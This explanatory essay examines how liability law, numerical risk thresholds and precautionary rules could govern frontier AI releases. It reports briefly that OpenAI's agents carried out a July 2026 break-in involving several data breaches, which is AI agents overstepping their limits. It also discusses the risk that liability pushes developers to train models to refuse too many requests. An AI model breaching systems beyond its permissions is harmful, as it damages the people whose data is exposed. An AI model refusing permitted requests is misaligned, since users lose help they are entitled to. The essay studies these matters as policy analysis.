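When a company releases a frontier model, it exposes people to some risk without their consent and without paying them. Economists call this a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to charge the cost to whoever creates it. Governments can do this with a carbon tax because each ton of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage wherever it comes from. Weil thinks a tax on AI risk would be hard to set because nobody can measure how much a particular decision by a developer adds to the danger. But if an AI system causes harm, people will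 often be able to trace it to that system and the company behind it, so he prefers to charge developers through liability.

A strictly liable developer has to consider the risk that remains after its precautions when it decides whether to release a model at all. In Ramakrishnan's example, the comprehensive safety regime leaves $200 million of expected harm. Suppose the developer expects to earn $150 million from the release after paying for that regime. If it would have to pay for a disaster, it does better not to release the model, because the expected harm exceeds its earnings. It would release the model if it expected a jury to excuse it for having been careful. This assumes the developer could pay a $200 billion award, which very few companies could.

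Weil also expects strict liability to encourage safety research. Under negligence, a developer has to use established safety practices but has little legal reason to invent better ones. Suppose a developer could spend $30 million on research that had an even chance of halving the residual risk, which would prevent $50 million of harm on average. A strictly liable developer would save money by doing the research, while one subject only to negligence law probably would not.

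Strict liability would help victims because they would not have to identify a precaution the developer failed to take. Henson considers this especially important for AI, since even developers don't fully understand how their systems reach their results. Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction doctrine would also spare some victims that burden, but a developer could still defeat their claims by proving that it had been careful. Under strict liability, a victim would still have to prove that the model caused the injury, which may be the hardest part of the case.

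Porcaro (2026) makes a similar argument in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, prompted by the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents ("ultrahazardous" is an older term for abnormally dangerous). He counts at least four breaches by the agents, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the first one he describes. He argues that guardrails will always be imperfect and that some risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever developers do. He would let a victim recover the full loss from either the company that hosts a model or the customer who uses it. Judges and juries would then not need to decipher the latest research to decide what reasonable care required.

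Porcaro's example doesn't support strict liability very well, because he writes that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. If better safeguards would have prevented the breaches, Posner would have applied negligence law, as he did with the leaking tank car. Porcaro also concedes that his proposal "isn't a slam-dunk" in court, because the traditional rule covers physical harm and these breaches mainly exposed data.

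Even strict liability would not cover some harms from a release. Weil imagines that Meta publishes the weights of a new model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI responds to the competition by taking less care and releasing a system that hurts people. No court would hold Meta liable, because the chain of causes is too indirect. Weil therefore thinks that published weights may need direct regulation as well.

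### Whether releasing a model can be careless in itself

Economists distinguish how carefully someone does something from how much of it he does. A truck driver who takes a long, scenic route to the shop may drive perfectly, but he exposes more pedestrians to the risk of an accident than he would on the short route. Ramakrishnan accepts that hardly any judge would let a jury find the driver negligent for taking the longer route. If the driver were strictly liable, he would take it only if it was worth more to him than the extra risk to other people.

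In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, an unpublished manuscript from July 2026 that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil applies this distinction to AI. Juries in negligence cases look for a precaution that the defendant should have taken. Weil argues that juries will find no such precaution when a failure comes from emergent model behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent", so negligence law will not hold the company liable. The mistake may have been to release the model, but he thinks a negligence court will not examine that decision if the company was otherwise careful.

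Ramakrishnan disagrees. He considers releasing a model despite a large residual risk a failure to take care in developing and releasing models. Whether an economist would call it a decision about care or about activity matters little, since jury instructions do not make that distinction. Social norms let people drive for pleasure despite the danger, but they do not let a company release a system that may do terrible things on the excuse that nobody could have prevented the harm.

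He relies partly on Lord Reid's remark in *Bolton v Stone* about grounds where cricket is too dangerous to play. His other main case is *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), about a woman who had taken the diet pill Redux and later died of a lung disease. Her family claimed that Wyeth, which sold the pill, should never have put it on the market. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company's duty of care can require it to give a warning, give a stronger one, or take a drug off the market. A company breaches that duty if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is "too harmful to be used by anyone".

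These cases show that Weil goes too far if he means that a court can never find the decision to go ahead negligent. The commentary on section 520 also supports Ramakrishnan, since it says that merely carrying on an activity may be negligent if its value does not justify its risk. But the cases do not show that a plaintiff would often win such a claim against an AI company. The cricket club won *Bolton v Stone*, so Lord Reid did not need his remark to decide the case. In *Lance* the court allowed the family to bring the claim but did not find that Wyeth had been careless. A drug too harmful for anyone is also an extreme case, whereas most frontier models are useful to nearly all their users and dangerous because of what a few users might do or because of a rare failure.

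*Lance* may be more helpful to a plaintiff who argues for something short of withholding the model altogether. The court described a range of duties between a warning and full withdrawal. By analogy, a plaintiff could argue that the developer should have offered the model only to vetted customers, or kept the weights private. A jury could accept that argument without deciding that the model should not exist.

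Ramakrishnan acknowledges that judges sometimes refuse to let a jury decide whether a whole activity was negligent. He cites commentary in the *Restatement (Third)* on claims that merely manufacturing a product is careless. Under that commentary, a court may consider wider social concerns and rule that the company owed no duty. A judge reluctant to let a jury in effect ban a major AI product could rely on that passage.

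In the example above, the developer would gain $150 million by imposing $200 million of expected harm on other people. If nobody else benefits, the release is unjustified, and a court willing to examine the decision would find the developer negligent. Strict liability and negligence would then both discourage the release. But if other people benefit enough to make the release reasonable, the developer has not been careless, and only strict liability would compensate the victims.

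Weil's argument about unpredictable behaviour also creates a problem for strict liability. Section 20 requires a foreseeable risk, and Henson reads the commentary to mean that an actor who neither knew nor should have known of the danger is not strictly liable. She would revise the test so that courts could count AI's unpredictability as a danger in itself. Judges might not need this revision. If they ask only whether the developer could foresee this general kind of harm, as they usually do in negligence cases, the developer's public warnings would often be enough to show that it could.

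### Misuse by other people

Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into other people's cryptocurrency accounts, or a model speeds up sending email and a criminal uses it to spread malicious software. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually every court would refuse to hold the developers liable merely because their models made these crimes possible. He is surely right, but this is an objection only to strict liability for every misuse of AI, and Henson expressly says she does not want strict liability for all the harm AI causes.

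A rule limited to very dangerous capabilities would still meet resistance, because courts have generally refused to apply strict liability to people who sell dangerous things. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Supreme Court of Oregon rejected a strict liability claim against a gun manufacturer. The danger has to come from the activity itself, and guns are dangerous because people misuse them. Section 20 has the same effect because it counts only the risk that remains when everyone takes reasonable care. If a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen, the developer could argue that there would have been no such risk if the terrorist had not misused it. Under current law, it is easier to argue for strict liability when a model malfunctions or acts outside its instructions than when a person misuses it.

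The comparison with a gun manufacturer is imperfect. A manufacturer loses control of a gun once it is sold, but a company that sells access to a model still runs it on its own computers while the criminal uses it. Porcaro's proposal to make the host liable would fit that situation. Published weights look more like guns, because the developer no longer controls them. If courts made liability depend on that control, they would treat a company more leniently for choosing the kind of release it cannot reverse.

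*Guille v. Swan* (1822) is a precedent for making someone pay for damage that other people did. A balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden, and a crowd broke in after him and trampled the plants. The court made him pay for the crowd's damage as well as his own, because a balloon landing in the city would naturally draw a crowd. The case offers only modest support for making a developer pay for an act of terrorism, because the onlookers were not determined criminals.

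Legislatures can instead impose strict liability, which applies whatever care the developer took. The Legal Priorities Project, a research group, recommended to the US Senate that developers be strictly liable when someone uses their technology to attack critical infrastructure or to cause harm with certain high-risk weapons, according to *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*. The group also recommended strict liability for the malicious use of stolen models and published weights.

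Ramakrishnan worries that companies could not insure against liability under such a rule, because people can misuse or modify a general-purpose model in so many ways. Suppose a university obtains a model's weights and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. It seems wrong to make the original developer pay for the university's mistake. Courts have made similar decisions about component parts. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court refused to hold manufacturers of sound parts liable for injuries caused by other companies' products used with those parts, partly because it doubted that manufacturers could insure against unknown hazards. The worry is weaker if the law covers only a few named kinds of catastrophe, since an insurer then knows what it is covering, although the possible losses are much larger.

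### What counts as a dangerous capability

A rule limited to dangerous capabilities has to define them. Ramakrishnan compares three models. One can carry out a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure by itself, another can find flaws in sophisticated code, and the third can find flaws only in simple code. He sees no natural boundary between them, since each is just more likely to do serious harm than the next. A court that tries to draw a line will end up asking how risky each release is and what justifies it, which it could do more openly in a negligence case.

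Lawmakers often set a cutoff where differences are gradual, as they do with speed limits. But they would have to update a cutoff for AI capabilities as the technology changed, and courts would have to decide whether a model crossed it when a user added better software around the model.

The Legal Priorities Project's proposal largely avoids this problem because it defines liability by the harm. A court would ask whether someone had used the model in an attack on critical infrastructure, and would not have to classify the model's abilities. Such a rule would leave most injuries from AI to negligence law, as Ramakrishnan points out about any narrow form of strict liability, but that is not a serious objection for people mainly concerned with catastrophes.

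### Benefits the developer cannot capture

Suppose the model in the example would also bring its users $500 million in benefits beyond what they pay for it. Adding the developer's $150 million profit and subtracting the $200 million of expected harm, releasing the model would make society $450 million better off. A strictly liable developer would still withhold it, because the developer would expect to pay $200 million in damages and earn only $150 million. Weil's claim that strict liability would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the benefits is therefore true only if the developer receives all the benefits, or if someone compensates it for the benefits that go to others.

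In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam-powered traction engine set fire to a haystack. The English judge wrote that a dangerous machine "ought to be suppressed" if it does not earn enough to pay for the damage it causes. This is sensible if the owner receives most of the benefit. If he does not, liability can drive useful products off the market. Ramakrishnan thinks this probably happened to some vaccines, and he cites research finding that the American vaccine market recovered after Congress shielded manufacturers from lawsuits.

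Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise the benefits. In the example, any payment of more than $50 million would make the release worthwhile, and the victims of a disaster would still have a claim. Weil notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to such subsidies. He regards a rule that lets developers leave some of their risk to other people as a hidden subsidy, and a poorly targeted one, because it rewards dangerous releases as readily as beneficial ones. The law review article *Just Strict Liability* makes a related criticism of judges and legislators who choose between strict liability and negligence on policy grounds, which is that they can in effect subsidise the activities they favour by applying a lenient negligence rule.

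Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a strictly liable developer from training its model to refuse too many requests. The company receives the money no matter how the model answers, and it loses very little when the model refuses. To change that, the government would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances. He doubts that Congress would create such a scheme or that officials could run it.

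He is persuasive about the everyday behaviour of a model, but less so about the decision to release it. A government could change the developer's choice in the example by offering a payment that depends on the release. To set the right amount, however, it would need to estimate both the benefits and the expected harm, and politicians might not want to explain why they were paying a company to release a model that could cause a disaster. Without a subsidy, strict liability will sometimes keep a worthwhile model off the market, while under negligence the victims of a worthwhile release will sometimes receive no compensation.

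The conflict is smaller if strict liability covers only a few catastrophic harms. A developer would have no new reason to make its system refuse questions about medicines or write worse emails. The developer would become more cautious about pathogens and attacks on power grids, where an extra refusal usually harms society less than a successful attack would. Cybersecurity would remain difficult, because attackers and defenders often need the same help.

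## Numerical risk thresholds set before release

Negligence law and strict liability would both let the developer in Ramakrishnan's example release its model with a 0.1% chance of disaster. Supporters of numerical risk thresholds would ask whether 0.1% is too high. If society had set the maximum at 0.01%, the developer would have to cut the remaining risk by 90% or withhold the model, regardless of how much it had spent on safety or how profitable the model would be.

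A risk threshold is a stated maximum probability of a given harm, above which an activity may not go ahead. Regulators already use such limits for aircraft, nuclear plants, ships and rocket launches. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how such thresholds could work for AI developers. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that neither engineers nor self-certifying companies should choose acceptable failure rates, and calls for public deliberation on them.

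*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends "affirmative safety", which puts the burden on the developer to show that it is within the risk limit. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would require developers of the most capable systems to give extensive guarantees of safety and controllability both before building them and before releasing them.

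### What a threshold has to specify

A rule that the chance of catastrophe must stay below 1 in 10,000 is usable only if it also specifies what a catastrophe is, what period the limit covers and whose activities count.

Definitions of catastrophe vary widely. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, using figures from frontier AI laws, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). An MIT-led survey of experts used a threshold of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, according to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* Smaller disasters are more likely than larger ones, so the same model could meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 for disasters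 that kill a million people but exceed it for disasters that kill 50. Regulators often address this by setting lower probability limits for higher death tolls.

The rule also has to define the event whose probability it limits. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a system can look safe when measured by the chance of harm per interaction and dangerous when measured by the chance of any harm in a year. Suppose each conversation with a chatbot has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a catastrophe, and people hold a billion conversations with it every day. The chance of at least one catastrophe within a year is then about 31%.

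A one-year rule would suit companies' planning, but it would miss attacks that take longer to prepare. Koessler and colleagues note that a terrorist group may need several years to develop a biological weapon. The problem is worse for published weights, which people can keep using long after the developer stops supporting the model.

The rule also has to specify which dangers it adds together. American launch regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, roughly the sum of the old limits. If an AI regulator set separate limits of 1 in 10,000 for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, it would be allowing a total risk of about 3 in 10,000.

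The most important choice may be whether the limit applies to each release, each firm or the whole industry. Suppose five firms each make ten releases in a year, and every release carries the maximum risk allowed.

| What the limit of 1 in 10,000 covers | Chance of at least one catastrophe from the year's releases |
|---|---|
| Each release | about 0.5% (1 in 200) |
| Each firm's releases in a year | about 0.05% (1 in 2,000) |
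| The industry's releases in a year | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

If an industry releases fifty models a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Over ten years at that pace, it reaches about 4.9%. These calculations assume that the risks are independent. Later releases add less risk if the same terrorists would have used whichever model came out first. To hold the whole industry to 1 in 10,000 a year, a regulator would have to divide that risk among competitors, allowing each of the fifty releases only about 1 in 500,000.

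Finally, some dangers exist without AI. People hacked power grids before there were capable models, so it would be odd to hold a developer responsible for the whole risk of such attacks. Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what already exists. They would measure it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

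A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline used for comparison. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that some developers use human performance or an earlier state of the world, while others use their own previous model or a competitor's. It warns that total risk can climb unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. Suppose the limit on added risk is 1 in 10,000 per year, and each new model adds just under that before becoming the baseline for the next. After fifty releases, the yearly risk has risen by nearly half a percentage point, and no developer has broken the limit. A fixed baseline would prevent this, though a regulator would have to estimate what the world was like before the models existed.

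### The limits other industries use

The best-known risk threshold comes from aviation. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, a failure that would kill several people should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts this to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

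The number applies to each kind of failure, not to the aircraft's overall risk of crashing. It is based partly on accident records and partly on an assumption. According to *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance document, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that engineers then assume a large aircraft has about 100 failures that could cause a fatal accident, and divide that rate equally among them.

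Manufacturers can't fly a new aircraft for a billion hours to see whether it meets the limit, so they have to calculate the probability from how the parts fail and how failures combine. The FAA generally regards a purely numerical analysis as insufficient, and it separately requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe. It doesn't apply the probability limits to emergency evacuation equipment, because so many different circumstances can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine the probabilities. Manufacturers instead have to install particular design features or demonstrate the equipment's reliability. This exception is as relevant to AI as the numerical limit, since a general-purpose model is also used in a huge variety of circumstances.

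Nuclear regulators had much less experience to draw on. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees American reactors. According to its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, no method existed until 1975 for calculating the overall risk of the most common kind of reactor. Before then, engineers made pessimistic assumptions about a few hypothetical accidents and designed for those. In 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island, the commission's advisory committee proposed keeping the chance of large-scale fuel melting below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Engineers now track a similar quantity, core damage frequency, which is the expected rate of accidents that severely damage the reactor core.

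A fleet of 100 reactors that just met this goal would have one meltdown per century on average, so it would take a very long time to confirm from its operating record that it was meeting the goal. The evidence has to come mainly from models of how equipment and operators fail. Because of earthquakes, sabotage and combinations of failures, the committee doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that the frequency was much lower than 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor. It therefore proposed a further limit on the chance that a meltdown, if it happened, would release a large amount of radioactivity. An AI regulator could likewise assess separately how likely a model's safeguards are to fail and how much damage would follow.

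The NRC also has goals for people who live near a plant. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other causes. There are good health statistics on the other risks, but the reactor's contribution still has to be calculated. The goals are in a policy statement, not regulations, although they have influenced the commission's decisions about new safety requirements.

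Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses bands instead of a single limit. For the British nuclear industry, Koessler and colleagues report that a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The HSE based its bands partly on the risks that people accept in ordinary activities such as driving, so the evidence behind them is mostly about everyday deaths.

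The ALARP duty requires more precaution than the Hand formula. In the earlier example, the fourth safety regime would cost three times the harm it prevented, so a developer could decline it without being negligent under the Hand formula. Under an ALARP duty, the developer would have to pay for it unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented. Critics complain that "grossly disproportionate" is vague and that the duty can encourage excessive caution.

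*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends ALARP for handling even the smallest chance of human extinction, a harm that can seem infinitely severe. But if the harm really were infinite, no finite cost of reducing the risk would be disproportionate, and the developer would have to keep spending for ever. The upper and lower limits are more useful here because a regulator can apply them without putting a price on extinction.

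### Deriving a limit for AI

One way to choose a limit is to find the probability at which the expected deaths outweigh the benefits:

highest acceptable probability = net benefit ÷ (number of deaths × value of preventing one death)

Suppose a catastrophe would kill 100,000 people and the government values preventing one death at $10 million. The loss would be $1 trillion. A release that would bring society $500 million in benefits is then worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is below 1 in 2,000. A regulator that wanted a fivefold margin of safety would set the limit at 1 in 10,000.

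Regulators have put explicit prices on lives before. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee suggested spending up to $1 million to avert a delayed death from cancer and up to $5 million to avert an early death. It also counted early deaths slightly more heavily when one accident would cause many of them. For shipping, regulators used aviation to work out how much benefit would justify one death, and they measured benefit by companies' revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this measure would suit AI, because revenue may not reflect the value of scientific advances.

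A more serious problem with the formula is that its limit rises with each developer's forecast of its own benefits. If the benefits were $50 billion, it would permit a 5% chance of killing 100,000 people. Such a limit hardly constrains developers, and it brings back the comparison of costs and benefits that negligence law already makes. Koessler and colleagues argue that society should consider benefits when it sets the limit, but note that under some guidance a company may not use them to justify exceeding it. This means choosing a typical or generous figure for the benefits in advance and then refusing the occasional release that would have been worth the risk.

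*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses an economic model to argue that society should accept a single, immediate risk of human extinction from AI only if the probability is below 0.28%. This limit depends heavily on how the model values extra consumption, and it applies to AI as a whole rather than to one release. If fifty releases each carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, their combined risk would be about 0.5%, well above the limit.

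The other approach is to compare AI with risks that people already tolerate. In the 1960s the engineer Chauncey Starr studied how societies accept risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) credits him with distinguishing individual risk, now defined as the yearly chance that a particular person dies, from societal risk, the chance of one event that kills many people. This distinction is very important for AI.

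Many regulators limit individual risk to one in a million per year. If a catastrophe killed 100,000 people at random in a world of 8 billion, each person's chance of dying in it would be 1 in 80,000. A catastrophe with an 8% chance of happening each year would still meet that limit. Limits on societal risk are much stricter. The Dutch nuclear industry allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, and divides the limit by 100 whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold. Extended to 100,000 deaths, that rule gives a limit of 1 in 10 trillion per year.

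Societal risk is the better comparison because a limit on individual risk largely ignores how many people a catastrophe kills at once. But regulators disagree about societal risk too. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which a British authority accepts a yearly chance of 1 in a million that transporting dangerous substances causes an accident that kills 1,000 people, while a Swiss authority accepts only 1 in 100 billion for such accidents at fixed installations and in tunnels. A developer could never demonstrate that it met the stricter figures. Other industries' limits do not single out 1 in 10,000 as the right figure for AI, so anyone who proposes it has to defend it as a political choice.

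### From a limit on risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, that triggers extra safeguards. Testers can measure what a model can do more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance that it will contribute to a massacre.

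To apply a risk threshold, a company needs a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's abilities to the harm. Suppose the threshold allows a release to add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 50 people. Suppose also that experts estimate a 5% chance that some group will seriously attempt such an attack in a given year, and a 1% chance that the attempt would succeed without the AI model. If the AI model would raise the chance of success to 3%, it adds 5% × 2%, or 0.1%, to the yearly risk. That is ten times the limit, so the company would need safeguards that remove at least nine tenths of the added risk.

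The company can also work backwards from its risk threshold. A model that raised the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points would add exactly 1 in 10,000 to the risk, so the company would set its capability threshold at that level of assistance and design tests to detect it. All these figures are invented to illustrate the method. Testers who use it do not have to estimate the number of terrorists each time a new model is ready. They do need to revisit the threshold when the world changes, because if twice as many groups attempted attacks, the same model would add twice the risk.

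Without a risk threshold, a company may choose capability thresholds that are far stricter for one danger than for another. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and neglected how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too lax, but it can also make it needlessly strict, because the people who would misuse the capability may be few or may have no access to the model.

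The estimates could also affect a release directly. If a release exceeded the risk threshold, the company might have to run further tests with outside evaluators, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto it. But Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that the estimates suggest allows too much risk, if it has good reason to think the estimates are unreliable. This exception is reasonable given the state of the evidence, but it weakens one of their own arguments for thresholds, that a company should not be able to decide what risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. A company that wants to release a model can nearly always find some fault with an unwelcome estimate.

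Later proposals go further towards a binding number. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* would have each developer commit to a risk tolerance, then translate it into warning signs and targets that its safeguards must reach. The tolerance would eventually combine a probability with a severity, as in aviation. Until then, developers could describe scenarios of different severity and give each a maximum probability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* adds that limits should include a margin of safety for errors in the estimates, and that companies should not set the limits alone.

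Governments have not adopted a numerical risk threshold for releasing AI systems. *Bounding the Black Box*, published in April 2026, found that no major jurisdiction had publicly set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. The EU's Code of Practice leaves developers to define their own criteria for accepting a risk.

### How companies decide a release

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by estimated risk or by capability, among other things. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that developers most often use capabilities.

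Under a typical company framework, staff test a new model for dangerous abilities, for example in biology or hacking. If the model falls below the relevant capability threshold, the company may release it with ordinary safeguards; otherwise, the company must add stronger ones first. Some frameworks also include benefits in the decision, and some allow a company to relax its safeguards when rivals do not match them.

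OpenAI's June 2026 finding about novices and biological threats is the sort of result that triggers stronger safeguards. It describes an ability, so comparing it with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would also require knowing how many novices are likely to try, how often they would get past the safeguards, and how many of those who did would manage to kill people.

OpenAI made a more drastic decision three months later. Harvard Gazette reports that the company announced it would pause training of its most advanced models because of safety concerns. This decision concerned training rather than release, but it shows that a company can stop without a government setting a numerical limit. Without a stated maximum, however, outsiders cannot check whether the risk was ten times too high or only slightly too high, or whether it has fallen far enough for the company to resume.

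*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies on how clearly they state the risk they will accept. One company's framework scored 4%. It sets a threshold for models that help with cyberattacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", but does not define "severe". The company also promises to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level without defining it. The graders acknowledge that the science is immature, but argue that the company must already be using some risk tolerance when it decides to release a model, and should publish that tolerance with a probability and a severity.

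*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* reported in February 2025 that no developer had explicitly set a tolerance of that kind. In an April 2026 review of the field, Ziosi and colleagues still described capability thresholds as a substitute for stating the likelihood and severity of harm. A company that follows its framework perfectly may therefore be accepting a risk of 1 in a million or 1 in 100, and the public cannot tell which from the framework.

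### Whether the number means anything

The main objection to numerical thresholds is that a precise limit is of little use if the risk estimate is not credible. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000. The developer estimates its new model's risk at 1 in 20,000, and a critic estimates it at 1 in 50. Whether the model meets the limit then depends on whose estimate the regulator believes. The industry would need about 30,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe to show from experience alone that the risk is below 1 in 10,000.

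Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises the assumptions and mathematics behind seemingly precise claims about catastrophic risk. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that talk of extinction leads people to neglect probability. It gives the example of physicists on the project that became the Manhattan Project, who asked in 1942 whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself, and the first test went ahead three years later. The physicists could work from a theory of how energy escapes from a reaction, while AI developers have no comparable theory. But the example supports thresholds in one respect, because a threshold fixes the severity of the harm and then makes people argue about its probability, which is what the critics say they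 want.

A threshold may also make risk estimates less accurate. A developer that can release its model only if the risk is below 1 in 10,000 has a strong incentive to estimate it at 1 in 20,000. Koessler and colleagues suggest that separate assessors could each estimate one stage of a biological attack, such as acquiring the pathogen or releasing it, so that no assessor controls the total. This would make deliberate manipulation harder, but small biases would still multiply across the stages. If each of five estimates is half what it should be, the combined estimate is 32 times too low. A regulator would need outside assessors and probably its own estimates.

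Supporters reply that companies make these judgments anyway, and that stating a number lets others challenge them. The NRC's advisory committee took this view in 1979. It accepted that engineering judgment would often be the only or the main basis for a decision, but thought that numerical goals would give people something to measure that judgment against. In the biological example, the company has to write down that there is a 5% chance of a serious attempt each year. Intelligence officials, who know more about terrorist groups than an AI company does, can then tell it that the figure is too low, which they could not do if it had only promised to keep the risk "acceptable".

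Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could require developers to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer might claim that a release adds less than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of a biological attack. It would have to support each part of that claim, for example with tests of how much the model helps novices and records of how often attackers get past the safeguards. A reviewer could reject the case because one test was weak, without producing a better estimate of the whole risk.

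The reply is a persuasive argument for disclosing the number, because a number with stated assumptions is easier to criticise than a vague assurance, even if it is wrong by a factor of a hundred. It is a weaker argument for using the number as a rule for deciding releases, because criticism may show only that nobody knows whether the model is over the limit.

Companies are also unlikely to publish risk estimates voluntarily, since a stated risk of mass death, like a worrying test result, could help a future plaintiff. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the risk thresholds, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when other people bear the risk. A regulator could require every developer to publish an estimate, so that no firm would be at a disadvantage for disclosing its own.

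A regulator that sets a numerical limit would still need a rule for models whose credible risk estimates fall on both sides of it. It could follow the FAA's treatment of evacuation equipment and require specific safeguards and reliability tests where nobody can calculate a meaningful probability. A stricter regulator could refuse the release until the developer showed that even the pessimistic estimates were below the limit.

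## Precautionary duties when the harm could be catastrophic

A regulator that refuses a release until even pessimistic risk estimates are below its limit is following a precautionary principle, one of a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved that a serious threat is real. Supporters of these rules often point to asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded a possible harm because nobody had proved its cause, and by the time proof came it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

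### The three parts of a precautionary rule

According to Turner and Hartzell's *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004), the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the principle. A harm condition specifies the damage to be avoided, and a knowledge condition specifies how strong the evidence must be that an activity would cause it. The third part is the response required when both conditions are met, which can range from research into alternatives to a complete ban.

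One precautionary rule for AI might require developers to add safeguards before releasing a model if it could help someone kill thousands of people and tests show that it gives novices substantial help. Another might forbid developers from ever releasing a model that could conceivably cause human extinction. A developer could comply with the first rule and stay in business, but would probably have to close under the second.

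The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Turner and Hartzell point out that this does not require any particular action. A developer that skipped a safety test because nobody had proved the danger would break the principle, but one that skipped it because it was expensive would not.

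The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has called such weak versions of the precautionary principle trivial, because everyone already accepts them. The philosopher Daniel Steel disagrees, arguing that if governments may not use uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, they also may not rely on a decision method that requires reliable probabilities. People have also used the lack of proof to argue against regulation in many historical cases.

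A stronger version of the precautionary principle came from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Under the Wingspread statement, people should take precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof, and the people it may affect must take part in the decision.

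Turner and Hartzell complain that the Wingspread statement leaves open who must pay and which measures to take. They distinguish abstaining from an activity, making harm less likely, reducing the amount of harm, and repairing the damage. An AI developer could, respectively, withhold a model, filter dangerous requests, limit how many people can use the model, or set money aside for victims. A duty to "take precautions" does not specify which of these the developer must do.

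### Who has to prove what

Suppose a year of testing leaves experts divided over whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. On the same evidence, the developer may sell the model if a regulator has to prove danger before it can act, but not if the developer has to prove safety.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reversed burden of proof requires the developer to prove safety only to a certain standard, so critics misread the proposal when they object that it would end all progress because nobody can prove a technology perfectly safe. Most of the disagreement is then over what the standard should be.

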